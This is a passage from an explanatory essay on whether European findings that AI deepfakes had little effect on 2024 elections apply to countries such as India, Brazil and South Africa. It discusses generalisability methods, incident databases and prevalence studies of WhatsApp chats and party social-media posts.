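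The original study may also include nobody who resembles some of the voters in the other country. Suppose 40% of Indian voters get their political news from groups that party organisers run, and no German participant does. Another 30% rely on ordinary messaging groups and 30% on feeds and broadcasters. The average effect in India is then 1.5 + 0.4*u* points, where *u* is the effect among people in the party-run groups, and the German experiment provides no estimate of *u*. If *u* is between 0 and 4 points, the Indian average is between 1.5 and 3.1. Researchers can report that range, limit their claim to the other 60% of voters, or use a statistical model to extrapolate. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) calls the requirement that a study include people from every relevant group "positivity of selection".

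### Four kinds of difference

So far the example has varied the voters and, in one case, their country. Degtiar and Rose list four ways a study can differ from its target: the people, the treatment, the outcome and the setting. Carrying over the size of an effect requires a separate assumption about each.

| Dimension | Possible difference between study and target | Assumption needed to carry over the size |
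| --- | --- | --- |
| Populations | Volunteers from an online panel; all voters | After adjustment for measured traits, people inside and outside the study respond alike |
| Treatments | A video on a survey page; the same video from a cousin | Both versions have the same average effect |
| Outcomes | Stated intention a few minutes later; a vote weeks later | The average effect on both outcomes is the same |
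| Contexts | One country's courts, parties and broadcasters; another's | Measured features of the context account for every way in which it changes the effect |

Whether a difference between countries is one of population or context depends on what varies within the study. If a German experiment includes both people who rely on messaging groups and people who don't, researchers can treat this as a population difference by estimating the effect for each and reweighting the estimates to match another country's population. But all the participants live under the same election authority and press laws, so researchers can't use the experiment to estimate how these change the effect. An experiment in several countries can provide some of that variation, although five countries offer only five combinations of institutions.

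Researchers have no general way to correct for differences in treatments or outcomes after a study is over. They have to design the study so that participants see something close to what voters see and the outcome they measure is close to a vote. This seriously limits research on deepfakes, because participants who watch a video on a survey page have no relative vouching for it and no group chat where they can ask whether it is real.

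Degtiar and Rose also mention the condition that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, but in an election it often does. Someone who sees a deepfake may describe it to people who haven't. If millions see it, the politician will respond and fact-checkers will publish corrections. Slough and Tyson point out that the usual assumptions also rule out effects that depend on an intervention's scale. An experiment with 2,000 participants provokes no response from the politician, so its result may not apply to a video that the whole country is discussing.

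### The size of an effect and its sign

Sometimes only the direction of an effect has to carry over to another country. For example, a fact-checker who wants to know whether corrections reduce belief in false stories in Indonesia as well as in Germany does not need to know exactly how much they reduce it.

A weaker assumption is that the effect in the target country lies between the smallest and largest effects researchers find when they deliberately vary the countries, treatments or outcomes they study. If a correction reduces belief in a false claim among Brazilians, Romanians and Indonesians, and its effect among Indians lies within the same range, it reduces Indians' belief too. This range assumption can fail, for example if Indians distrust the organisation that issues the correction, but it does not require researchers to measure every moderator.

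Results rarely agree across all countries, so researchers can test whether an effect exists in at least a given number of them. Suppose three experiments, each in a different country, give one-sided p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.) To test for an effect in at least one country, researchers multiply the lowest p-value by three, which gives 0.03. To test for at least two, they double the second-lowest, which gives 0.06. To test for all three, they use the highest, 0.20, unchanged. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, there is good evidence for an effect in at least one country but not quite enough for at least two.

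The European finding that deepfakes had "no meaningful effect on results" means that any effect was too small to matter. The weaker assumption concerns only the sign of an effect, which can be the same whether the effect is small or large, so it cannot show whether deepfakes were also negligible in India. It is more useful for studies of corrections and for experiments that test whether a kind of AI content persuades anyone at all.

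### When two studies measure the same thing

Researchers often compare countries by putting two published results side by side, which can easily mislead, as Slough and Tyson (2025) show in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*. They describe a study by its setting, the conditions it compares, and what it measures and how. They call two studies harmonised if both make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way.

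When studies in two countries produce different results, part of the gap is random error. Another part, the target discrepancy, comes from differences between the settings and is the part that matters for comparing countries. The rest, the artifactual discrepancy, comes from differences between the study designs. Suppose a German experiment compares people who see a deepfake with people who see no video, while an Indian one compares them with people who see a genuine video of the same politician. The measured effects could differ even if Germans and Indians responded identically. Researchers can attribute the gap beyond random error to the countries only if the studies are harmonised, meaning that their designs match.

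Running more studies reduces random error, but Slough and Tyson prove that adding a study with a different design can widen but never narrow the range of cases in which the signs of the effects disagree only because the designs differ. This risk is greatest for effects near zero, where a small difference in design is enough to turn a slightly positive effect into a slightly negative one. Many effects of political messages may be that small.

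In their book, Slough and Tyson compare two field experiments that gave voters in Brazil and Mexico information about incumbents. After good news, the estimated effect on support for the incumbent side was 3.7 points in Mexico, with a 95% confidence interval just above zero, and 0.4 points in Brazil, with an interval that included zero. A direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.32, so the data offer little evidence that the countries differ, although many researchers would conclude from the separate results that good news helps incumbents in Mexico but not in Brazil. The data also offer little evidence that the countries are alike, since the intervals are wide enough to allow a gap of nearly ten points. The studies also measured slightly different outcomes. Because of term limits, the Mexican study recorded votes for the incumbent's party, while the Brazilian study recorded votes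 for the incumbent.

### Findings that expire

The source and the target can also be the same country at different times, such as Germany in 2024 and Germany in 2026. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls the problem of applying past findings to the future "temporal validity" and argues that it is especially severe for research on the internet. His example is censorship during the Arab Spring. Studies from before the mid-2000s could not include people with smartphones. Once protesters could film events and share them, the old findings on how censorship affects protest lost much of their value. This is also an overlap problem, but the earlier researchers could not have known which group was missing.

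Munger distinguishes between changes in the make-up of a population and changes in the effect itself. Researchers can often account for a change in make-up by updating the weights. In the invented example, if the share of Indians who rely on messaging groups rises from 70% to 80%, the average effect rises from 3.1 to 3.4 points. If the effect within each group changes, researchers need new experiments.

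Publication can take long enough for a finding to go out of date. Munger's later essay *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* discusses experiments on Facebook and Instagram that researchers ran in 2020 and published in 2023. One gave some users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, so the study's comparison was out of date by the time it was published.

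Findings about deepfakes could also go out of date. Better software makes the videos more convincing, but people who have seen many fakes may become more suspicious, even of genuine recordings. It isn't clear which change matters more, so a 2024 estimate of deepfakes' effect could be too low or too high for 2026. Still, not every finding goes out of date at the same speed. People's reluctance to abandon their party, for instance, probably changes more slowly than the design of a feed. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity (2024)*, a reply to a later version of Munger's argument, suggests that he may be too pessimistic about what social scientists can do in practice.

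### Whether anyone can verify the conditions

One objection is that researchers can rarely check these conditions across countries. The crucial assumption concerns how Indians would respond in an experiment that nobody has run in India. Slough and Tyson compare the transport formula to adjusting for measured variables instead of randomising. Social scientists came to distrust that practice because an unmeasured variable could bias the result by an unknown amount, and Slough and Tyson see no reason to trust it more for comparisons between countries. Munger thinks Pearl's conditions are "so stringent as to be useless", though he finds the framework promising and would welcome a convincing demonstration.

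Extrapolation has a mixed record. Munger cites an experiment that researchers repeated at ten US sites, with 508,000 households in total. They had good data on the households, but when they used some sites to predict the effect at others, the errors were about ten times the statistical uncertainty of the estimates. He also cites a more successful study of the consequences of having more children, which used census data from 166 combinations of country and year. Models based on more than 50 of these combinations could generally predict the effect in another without bias. Research on deepfakes has far fewer comparable experiments than that.

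Pearl and Bareinboim accept that researchers may have only part of the knowledge their method requires, but reply that researchers can still use it to identify what that knowledge is and how much a conclusion depends on it. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Warning that India may be different is safer than stating the assumption that Indians and Germans with the same news habits respond alike, because a critic can propose a reason why they don't.

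As the objection says, the formula cannot produce a trustworthy Indian estimate from German data alone. But anyone who decides whether a finding applies abroad makes some assumption about how the countries differ, with or without a formula. Someone who applies the European finding to India unchanged is assuming that no relevant difference exists. Someone who rejects it because Indians use WhatsApp is assuming that messaging changes exposure or persuasion, and should be able to say which. Findley and colleagues add that studies of rich Western countries deserve the same scrutiny as studies of Malawi or Myanmar when their results are applied elsewhere.

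The formula also can't be applied to the European finding, because the Turing researchers inferred the lack of an effect instead of measuring it in an experiment, which leaves no group effects to reweight. The evidence on each link in the chain can be carried to another country, but each piece depends on different assumptions.

Before carrying a study's result to another country, a reader can ask:

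1. Which link in the chain did the study measure, and which did the researchers infer?
2. What did people see, what did the researchers compare it with, and how close is that to what happens in the target country?
3. Did the study measure a vote, a stated intention, a belief or only the presence of content?
4. Which moderators probably differ between the two countries, and did the study report separate results for them?
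5. Did the study include people like the target's voters?
6. Could people who are alike in every measured way still respond differently because of local parties, courts or news media?
7. Does the conclusion depend on the size of the effect or only on its sign?
8. When did the researchers collect the data, and what has changed since?

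## Counts of incidents and expert reviews

The Turing researchers, who work at the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), never measured an effect, so their verdict depends on how well they searched for cases and reasoned from them. For the UK election, Stockwell explains, they monitored "open-source literature", and most of the cases he describes come from investigations by the BBC, Channel 4 and other news organisations. They would have missed any fake that no journalist or researcher wrote about. They counted only cases that they could confirm as AI-made and that had gone viral: 16 in the UK campaign and 11 in the EU and French campaigns combined, according to IET. In his evidence to Parliament, Stockwell doesn't say how many views or shares a case needed to count as viral, and a lower threshold would presumably have produced a longer list.

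CETaS reported in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) that most of the viral UK fakes came from members of the public. They included deepfakes of candidates making controversial statements, and many of the people behind them said they were joking or trolling. Older methods had more effect, such as networks of automated accounts that posted thousands of fake comments, mostly without AI-made material, to make a party or a policy look popular. A Russian-linked operation called CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit its aims, but it often left the prompts in the published articles, which drew little engagement.

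### What "no evidence" rules out

CETaS itself has extended its verdict beyond Europe. Its final report of November 2024 refers to "no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered an election result" in places from the UK and the EU to Taiwan and India, as quoted in *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. CETaS was more cautious about the US, where it found far more viral AI content. It saw no conclusive evidence of an effect there but also had too little data to be sure, according to *Cyber security ـ AI impacted EU elections* (2024), a Euractiv article reposted by ECCI.

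Data was also scarce outside the US. In *Lessons Learned*, Stockwell (2025) calls for better access to platform data so that researchers can assess the most serious attempts to target voters. The American and European verdicts seem to differ mainly in the number of cases, so the European one depends heavily on counting those that other people had noticed.

How much we learn from finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find something. Take some invented numbers. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI content moved a national vote by five points, and monitoring of this kind would miss so large a shift one time in five. If researchers then find no sign of it, the chance falls to

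0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

Monitoring might miss a half-point shift 95% of the time, so finding none lowers the chance that one occurred only from 10% to about 9.5%. CETaS's verdict is therefore good evidence against a large effect but almost none against a small one.

Even in a landslide, a small effect can decide a seat. Labour won the 2024 UK election easily, but it took the London seat of Hendon by only 15 votes, so eight Labour voters switching to the runner-up would have changed the result. Stockwell himself thinks the risk is higher in local contests, because voters are more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers monitor those races.

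The official EU assessment is consistent with CETaS's findings. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, "did not detect any major disinformation incident" during the European Parliament elections, according to a report quoted in Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024). This finding covers disinformation of every kind, but it also relies on monitoring, so it adds little evidence about small effects.

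Stockwell's reasoning can be applied to other countries. One of the two reasons, that AI-made falsehoods were few compared with ordinary ones, is specific to particular campaigns, so researchers have to establish it again in each country. The other, that the audience mostly agreed with the content already, depends on how content reaches people. It should hold in an Indian WhatsApp group made up of party supporters, but it is less likely to hold in a group to which a BJP volunteer has added every voter on a page of the electoral roll.

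### Simon and Altay's five reasons

Simon and Altay explain more fully why generative AI had so little effect on the 2024 elections. They limit their explanation to "broadly democratic systems", meaning countries where voters choose their rulers in competitive elections. India fits that definition, although V-Dem has classified it as an electoral autocracy for several years.

Simon and Altay first argue that mass persuasion is difficult. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero. In another American study, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. Simon and Altay attribute this resistance partly to party loyalties that people form early in life and use to filter what they hear later. Many Brazilians have no such loyalty, so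 the American results may not apply to them. But the evidence also includes a meta-analysis of experiments with more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that participants were good at spotting false news and erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones.

Voters already receive more messages than they can take in, so an AI-made video is "another drop in the ocean". Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger impact where few messages circulate, but they doubt it would beat authentic content even there. A municipal race in a language with few news outlets is closer to that case than a German federal election is. A party with thousands of its own groups also has much less difficulty reaching people.

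The argument about microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to narrow groups or individuals, is that campaigns have made limited use of AI for it and that it has worked less well than people feared. Its use varies by country because it depends on data-protection law and on what parties know about voters. The Indian party workers who sent people videos about their own welfare benefits had unusually good information. Evidence from countries without such videos can't show whether they worked.

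Simon and Altay's claim that social, economic and personal factors outweigh AI content probably holds everywhere. It may hold more strongly in India, where caste, religion and local patronage shape many votes. This is a reason to expect AI content to have small effects, but even an effect far smaller than those of other factors can decide a close race.

Of these reasons, how people choose whom to trust depends most on the country. Most people rely on a few familiar sources, and a news outlet that used AI to mislead them would ruin its reputation once competitors exposed it. This deterrent works only if competitors are free to expose the outlet and its audience hears them. Simon and Altay's evidence of restraint comes from newsrooms in Western democracies, so we can infer little from it about outlets that a government or its business allies control.

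They add that false content mostly reaches a narrow fringe who seek it out. That describes the web, where people choose which sites to visit, better than group chats. Someone who joins a neighbourhood group for news about the water supply also receives the political rumours posted there.

### Seventy-eight deepfakes

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested the sceptical view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed all 78 uses of AI that the magazine *WIRED* had recorded in elections around the world in 2024 and judged that half were not meant to deceive. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve campaign material, for instance by translating a speech.

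For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the researchers estimated the cost of making something similar without AI by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice impersonator. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database featured a hired actor and used no AI at all. The cost comparison works for a single fake but not for large volumes, because no campaign could hire enough impersonators to telephone a million voters by name.

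Kapoor and Narayanan also compare the numbers of deepfakes and cheapfakes. One US project found seven times as many cheapfakes as AI-made items. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. On this evidence, Stockwell's point about low volume holds at least as well in South Asia as in the US.

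Their explanation may not apply as well elsewhere. Like Simon and Altay, they argue that extra supply changes little once demand is met, but they think this applies best to polarised, close races in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters. India does not meet those conditions, because the BJP's network is much larger than its rivals'.

Others doubt that cost and distribution explain the small number of deepfakes. *Generative Propaganda*, which draws on interviews in India and Taiwan, found that creators avoided hidden, derogatory uses of AI mainly because of the legal and reputational risks. If that is right, deceptive deepfakes could be much more common in a country where nobody fears a lawsuit or a scandal.

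### Counts that reach beyond Europe

Estimates of how common AI is in elections vary widely. CETaS found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections between January 2023 and May 2024, as TechInformed reported. IPIE (2025) found at least one incident in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *GenAI at the Ballot Box* refers to "nearly every national election" since mid-2023. Most of the variation probably comes from definitions, since CETaS looked for interference, while IPIE recorded every political use of generative AI that the media reported.

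CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes IPIE's 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation, although they include ordinary campaigning. IPIE classifies 69% of them as harmful, but that figure reflects how the incidents were portrayed, and IPIE says the impact on particular elections is difficult to measure.

The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) compared six countries in its *AI/Democracy Initiative*. It searched a news-monitoring service for articles about AI and the elections, using terms adapted to each country's language, and identified separate incidents by hand. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images* tracks deepfakes from September 2023 onwards, mainly through English-language news, and includes a case only if credible reporting covers it.

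| Count | What it includes | Where cases come from | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockwell and colleagues at CETaS | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | Published reports and investigations | 16 in the UK; 11 in the EU and French elections |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Political uses of AI in 2024 | *WIRED*'s database | 78, half of them not deceptive |
| German Marshall Fund | AI-made images, audio and video | Mainly English-language news; fact-checkers | 133 when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote |
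| IPIE | All reported political uses in 50 countries | Global media | 215 |
| DGAP | Incidents in six countries | News articles | Most in the US, fewest in South Africa |

IPIE counted an average of about four incidents per country. CETaS found 16 in the UK alone, using a narrower definition, which suggests that closely monitoring one country will uncover several times more incidents than a global database contains. In DGAP's data, the US had the most news articles and the most incidents, and South Africa had the fewest of both, so this ranking may also reflect news coverage more than AI use. DGAP acknowledges this selection bias, especially for incidents that stay on social media.

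If *N* incidents happen in a country and a database records a share *r* of them, the count is *N* × *r*. Suppose the database records half of British incidents but only a twentieth of Indian ones. A count of 16 for each country would then mean 32 incidents in the UK and 320 in India.

Three things probably make *r* lower in India, Brazil or Indonesia than in the UK. First, compilers who search in English miss stories in Tamil or Portuguese. They also miss stories in Slovak and Romanian, so this bias exists within Europe too. Second, fact-checkers examine a smaller share of what circulates where there are few of them for the number of languages. Third, fakes that stay in private chats may never reach a reporter. The news site Rest of World set up its own tracker partly to correct for the bias towards English, one of its journalists told GIJN, an international network of investigative reporters.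 Counting is laborious even on public platforms. For Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, researchers had to look through Meta's and Google's political ads one at a time, because nobody could search the ad libraries for the label that marks AI content. They found 71 examples.

Other biases inflate the counts. Journalists are more likely to write about an AI fake than about an old photograph with a false caption, and they sometimes mistake conventional editing for AI. On balance, these databases almost certainly undercount AI use, especially outside the English-speaking world, so a low count for India is poor evidence that India had few deepfakes.

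AI's share of recorded misinformation is a safer measure than the number of AI incidents, because closed apps and a shortage of fact-checkers hide cheapfakes as well as deepfakes. Project Shakti, a Google-supported alliance of Indian fact-checkers and news publishers, found AI-made content in about 2% of the stories it reviewed during India's 2024 election. Fact-checkers chose those stories, so the share among what voters saw could be different. But even if fact-checkers were five times as likely to catch other false material as a deepfake, AI would account for only about 9% of the total. Misleading AI content was therefore probably a small part of India's misinformation, as it was of Britain's. Project Shakti's figure is much weaker evidence about AI use in general, since fact-checkers have no reason to review a party's authorised AI video of its own leader.

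### Harm that the counts miss

Critics of the sceptics mostly accept that no one has shown that AI changed the result of a national election. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities, argues that this early evidence is no reason to relax, partly because of the volume of synthetic content. Other critics point to harms that a count of viral fakes would not reveal.

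Harassment is the best documented of these harms. Examples include the pornographic deepfakes of British politicians and the demeaning content that International IDEA recorded in Brazil and Mexico. CETaS also found that online abuse spiked against people targeted by viral fakes in the UK. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that non-consensual images are a real danger but treat them as a different problem from political misinformation. That separation is reasonable if the question is whether a video changes a vote, but not if harassment leads women not to stand, because that changes who voters can choose from.

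Poor moderation in small languages lets through false material of every kind, so it doesn't show that AI in particular does more damage where those languages are spoken. In Namibia, according to CIVICUS, sexist fakes exposed how poorly platforms moderated content in local languages, but these were cheapfakes.

Critics and sceptics draw different conclusions about trust from similar facts. During the UK campaign, people falsely accused a Reform UK candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse. Full Fact (2026), the British fact-checking charity, warns that some campaigns now aim to create so much confusion that people stop trusting any information. Simon and Altay reply that alarm about AI may itself lower trust in democracy. The Reform rumour fits their view fairly well, since no deepfake was involved. But their own evidence that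 people are too sceptical of true news supports Full Fact's concern, because such scepticism makes it easier to persuade voters that something real is fake, even though it also makes them harder to fool.

Critics most often cite Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 as an example of a close race. Two days earlier, during the legally required pre-election silence, audio clips appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. The clips were fake and, according to PoliticsHome, not hard to spot, but some people believed them. Šimečka's party came second with 18.0% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's Smer with 22.9%.

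The clips would have kept Šimečka from first place only if they led about 2.5% of all voters to switch from his party, Progressive Slovakia, to Fico's. If a quarter of voters heard the clips, that is a net 10% of those who heard them. Fico also needed two other parties to form a government, so first place alone did not decide who governed. Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but they missed the lead by about six points, and that gap is polling error rather than evidence of a late swing. Exit polls question people who have already voted, so a recording those people heard beforehand can't explain why the polls and the count disagreed.

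The Slovak case is better evidence about timing. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, note that people quickly exposed the AI fakes in Taiwan's election and in the US, where a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged voters to skip a primary. The Slovak silence period gave the target and the news media much less opportunity to respond. Any country with a similar rule has the same weakness, whether or not its voters use WhatsApp.

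### Europe since 2024

The number of political fakes in Europe has grown a great deal since the CETaS count. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) reports that elections in 2025 brought financial scams, attempts to keep people from voting and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* (Badgi, 2026), published in November by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes governments struggling to enforce their rules before misleading content reaches voters.

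The UK has the clearest numbers. NewsGuard's *TikTok deepfakes attack UK Prime Minister, government* traced 6,042 videos to a network of TikTok accounts, apparently run to earn money from views, that had grown to 73 accounts by October 2025. Experts told PoliticsHome's *MPs Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of Next Elections* that the danger had shifted from single viral deepfakes to large volumes of synthetic content. The article cites channels with 5.3 million subscribers that produced more than 56,000 videos and drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) cites a figure from *The Independent* that about 16.5 million UK adults came across political deepfakes in the month before the English local elections of May 2026. If that figure relies on people's memory, it leaves out the fakes they took for real and includes some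 genuine videos they doubted.

Those 56,000 videos averaged about 21,000 views each. A researcher looking for viral cases, as CETaS did in 2024, could overlook nearly all of them, and would also overlook a video that an Indian party posted in thousands of small groups. The verdict on June and July 2024 still stands, but it is now a much weaker basis for predicting the next British election because AI content is no longer scarce. The prediction now depends mainly on Stockwell's other reason, that the people watching already agree. That may well be true of a channel's subscribers, but less so of people to whom TikTok showed a video they hadn't asked for.

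## Samples of what voters saw and what parties posted

Prevalence is the AI-made share of a defined body of material, so researchers who measure it have to collect the ordinary material along with the fakes. This takes far more work than counting incidents, but it removes most of the bias from news coverage, because a fake can enter the data without anyone noticing it first. Researchers have done this for WhatsApp groups in northern India and for posts by German and American politicians.

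### Donated chats in Uttar Pradesh

Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, got round WhatsApp's encryption with data donation, in which consenting users hand over their own chats with identifying details removed. They recruited 3,547 people in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh, a mainly Hindi-speaking state of more than 220 million people. The donations covered about 6,500 groups and yielded 5.5 million messages and 2.1 million images from March to July 2024, a period that includes the whole national election. (The figures here follow a summary of the paper by the media scholar Fabio Giglietto.)

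The researchers searched for AI-made images in a random tenth of the collection, about 210,000 images. Gemma 3, a Google model that can interpret pictures, picked out possible cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checked them. Experts then reviewed the remaining 3,158 images and confirmed about 1,500 as AI-made, or 0.7% of the sample. Roughly half of the images the software had flagged were therefore not AI-made.

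The software also missed some AI images, so 0.7% is too low. The correction depends on recall, the share of AI images that a filter catches:

true share ≈ detected share / recall

Chauchard and Garimella estimated Gemma's recall by running it on a benchmark of known AI and real pictures and by checking a selection of the images it had discarded. Their corrected estimate of the share of AI-made images is about 1.1%, which implies a recall of roughly 0.64. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.9% to 1.8%, because the estimate depends on very rare errors. Four AI-made images in every thousand discarded would account for the whole correction.

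Even 1.1% is a lower bound. It allows for the AI images that Gemma missed, but not for those that GPT-4o or the experts wrongly rejected. The donation software also blurred faces to protect privacy, which may have hidden the best clue that someone had swapped a politician's face into a photograph.

About 67% of the AI images served to keep in touch, such as good-morning pictures and festival greetings, and another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political. Out of 10,000 images of all kinds, that makes

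10,000 × 0.011 × 0.037 ≈ 4

political AI images, or between 3 and 7 if we use the ends of the interval. About three of the four took the side of the ruling BJP.

This calculation assumes that the missed images resemble those the researchers found. They may not, since Gemma performed worst on the most photorealistic pictures, and a forger who wants to deceive voters would choose those. If a fifth of the missed images were political, the total would rise to about 11 per 10,000, which is still very few.

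The collection contains about 590 images per donor, so a rate of 4 per 10,000 comes to about one political AI image for every four donors over five months. People in highly partisan groups probably received several, and some images that arrived on a phone may have gone unseen. Political messages in general were common. In *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella classified 16% of messages as political in what seems to be an overlapping set of donations from the state, although only about 10% of the groups were explicitly political.

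Misinformation was also common in India before generative AI. Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, found that around 13% of images in public political WhatsApp groups before the 2019 election were known misinformation, mostly old pictures out of context, edited photographs and memes. Ordinary family and neighbourhood groups surely carry less, but even at a tenth of that rate they would contain 130 misleading images per 10,000. That is more than the total of 110 AI images per 10,000 that Chauchard and Garimella estimate, few of which were misleading.

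AI images were less likely than others to carry WhatsApp's "Forwarded many times" label. People may dislike their glossy look, or they may rarely forward greetings, whether or not AI made them. In Nemani and Garimella's data, 0.67% of greetings images had the label, compared with 1.43% of political images. Since most AI images were greetings or something similar, they would spread less than average even if nobody minded how they looked. Researchers would have to compare AI and ordinary images on the same subject to separate the two explanations.

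The 1.1% also covers only still images, so it leaves out videos, voice messages and the AI phone calls that Indian parties made to voters. Among political messages in Nemani and Garimella's data, 10.3% of videos had been forwarded many times, about seven times the rate for images. Videos are therefore the political material most likely to reach a large audience on WhatsApp, and a rare deepfake video could have travelled much further than the images did.

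### Viral messages and political groups

The same two researchers had published a smaller study, *How prevalent is AI misinformation* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024), in June 2024, days after voting ended. They drew on about two million WhatsApp messages from Uttar Pradesh, focused on 1,858 viral ones from 500 users, and found AI content in about 1% of those, according to Tech Policy Press. That is fewer than twenty messages. *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an early draft by Garimella that seems to describe part of the same work, reported fewer than a dozen AI items among some 2,000 that had gone viral between August and October 2023. The AI items included pictures of a gleaming new railway station in Ayodhya that people shared as real, and a video of a muscular Hindu monk abusing Muslims.

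This 1% and the later 1.1% both suggest that AI content was scarce, but they are shares of different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. The earlier figure covers viral text, images and video from before the campaign, and the later one covers images, most of which never went viral. If AI images are less likely to be forwarded, a sample of viral messages will contain a smaller share of them than the messages people actually receive.

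Gondwe's South African study, which Simon and Altay's evidence seemed to contradict, used a different kind of sample. He wanted to know how political falsehoods spread, so he looked for groups where people talked politics. His assistants found most of the 47 groups through public invitation links and their own contacts, and exported 22,384 messages sent between late February and the end of June 2024. The messages included deepfakes of Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the ruling African National Congress won, Eminem supporting the opposition Economic Freedom Fighters, and Donald Trump endorsing the new uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) party. Gondwe traced the Trump video from one large group to five others through three people who belonged to more than one group.

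This is good evidence of how a deepfake can move between private groups, but not of how common deepfakes were. Gondwe describes the groups as "saturated" with AI content, but his percentages describe the emotional appeal and style of messages he had already classified as disinformation. For example, 41% of those messages appealed to fear, whether or not they were made with AI. He gives view counts of 158,000 for the Trump video and 173,000 for the Eminem one, but notes that WhatsApp's privacy protections make exact viewership impossible to determine.

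Broader reviews of the same election found little AI content. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections* (2025) reports a limited presence of AI-driven disinformation. *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, says that generative AI played "only a limited role". These findings can be compatible with Gondwe's. If politically active groups carried 5% of a country's messages, and AI content made up 4% of messages there and 0.5% elsewhere, AI content would be eight times as common in the political groups but account for only about 0.7% of messages overall.

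### Party and candidate accounts

Public posts are easier to collect than private chats, so the European studies, which cover public posts, are more complete. Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, collected all 68,994 posts that more than 5,000 accounts of German parties and candidates published on Facebook and Instagram in the four weeks before the federal election of February 2025. A commercial detector, Sightengine, scored each picture and video still from 0 to 1. Trained coders then examined everything that scored at least 0.1, using captions, comments and image searches as well as the picture itself. They confirmed AI content in 945 posts, or 1.4%.

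Most parties hardly used it:

| Party or group | Posts with AI visuals | All posts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative for Germany (AfD), far right | 497 | 7,146 | 7.0% |
| Other major parties | 267 | 59,872 | 0.4% |
| 29 minor parties | 181 | 1,976 | 9.2% |

Kruschinski and Votta conclude that minor parties used AI more than major ones because it gave them cheap campaign pictures. The totals support this, but they mostly reflect heavy use by three parties. The centrist Party of Progress, the neo-Nazi party Die Heimat and the regionalist Bavaria Party produced 164 of the 181 AI posts. The other 26 minor parties together used AI in about 1% of their posts, and most of them never used it. Bergpartei had one of the highest rates, at 33%, because one of its three posts had an AI picture.

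Geise and colleagues (2025), in *A new face of political advertising*, also found that the AfD used AI images most, usually photorealistic ones and often without a label. Kruschinski and Votta quote the study's AI share as about 3.8% of posts, nearly three times the share they found for the same election. The difference in material explains at least part of the gap. Geise and colleagues looked only at Instagram posts by the major parties and their youth organisations over six weeks. They left out the Facebook pages of thousands of candidates and local branches, where a typical post may be a photograph from a market stall.

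CampAIgnTracker.de is a public collection of the AI pictures and videos that Kruschinski and Votta identified. A Dutch CampAIgn Tracker followed parties in the Netherlands in 2025 and 2026. Anyone can use collections like these to inspect what the parties made, but readers also need the total number of posts to tell whether a party with fifty AI pictures uses AI heavily or just posts a lot.

The largest study, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, November 2026), covers 12,977 US candidates who ran for offices from mayor to senator between 2023 and 2025. The researchers collected campaign websites, posts on X and emails where they could find them, and ran AI detectors on the text and images. The detectors classified 7.6% of about 30,000 texts and 6.1% of about 105,000 images as AI-made.

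The 6.1% figure is uncertain because no one checked that the flagged images were AI-made. The researchers had tested their image detector, GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 pictures from an earlier study, half of them labelled as AI. It missed about a third of the AI images (16.5% of all 340 pictures) and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others (5.2% of all 340). A detector that flags a tenth of ordinary pictures would report more than 6.1% even in a collection with no AI images. The false-alarm rate on campaign pictures must therefore be lower than in the test, but by an unknown amount, so the true share could be well below 6.1%. Some of the test labels were probably wrong too. The text figure is more reliable because independent evaluations have found few false alarms from the text detector, Pangram.

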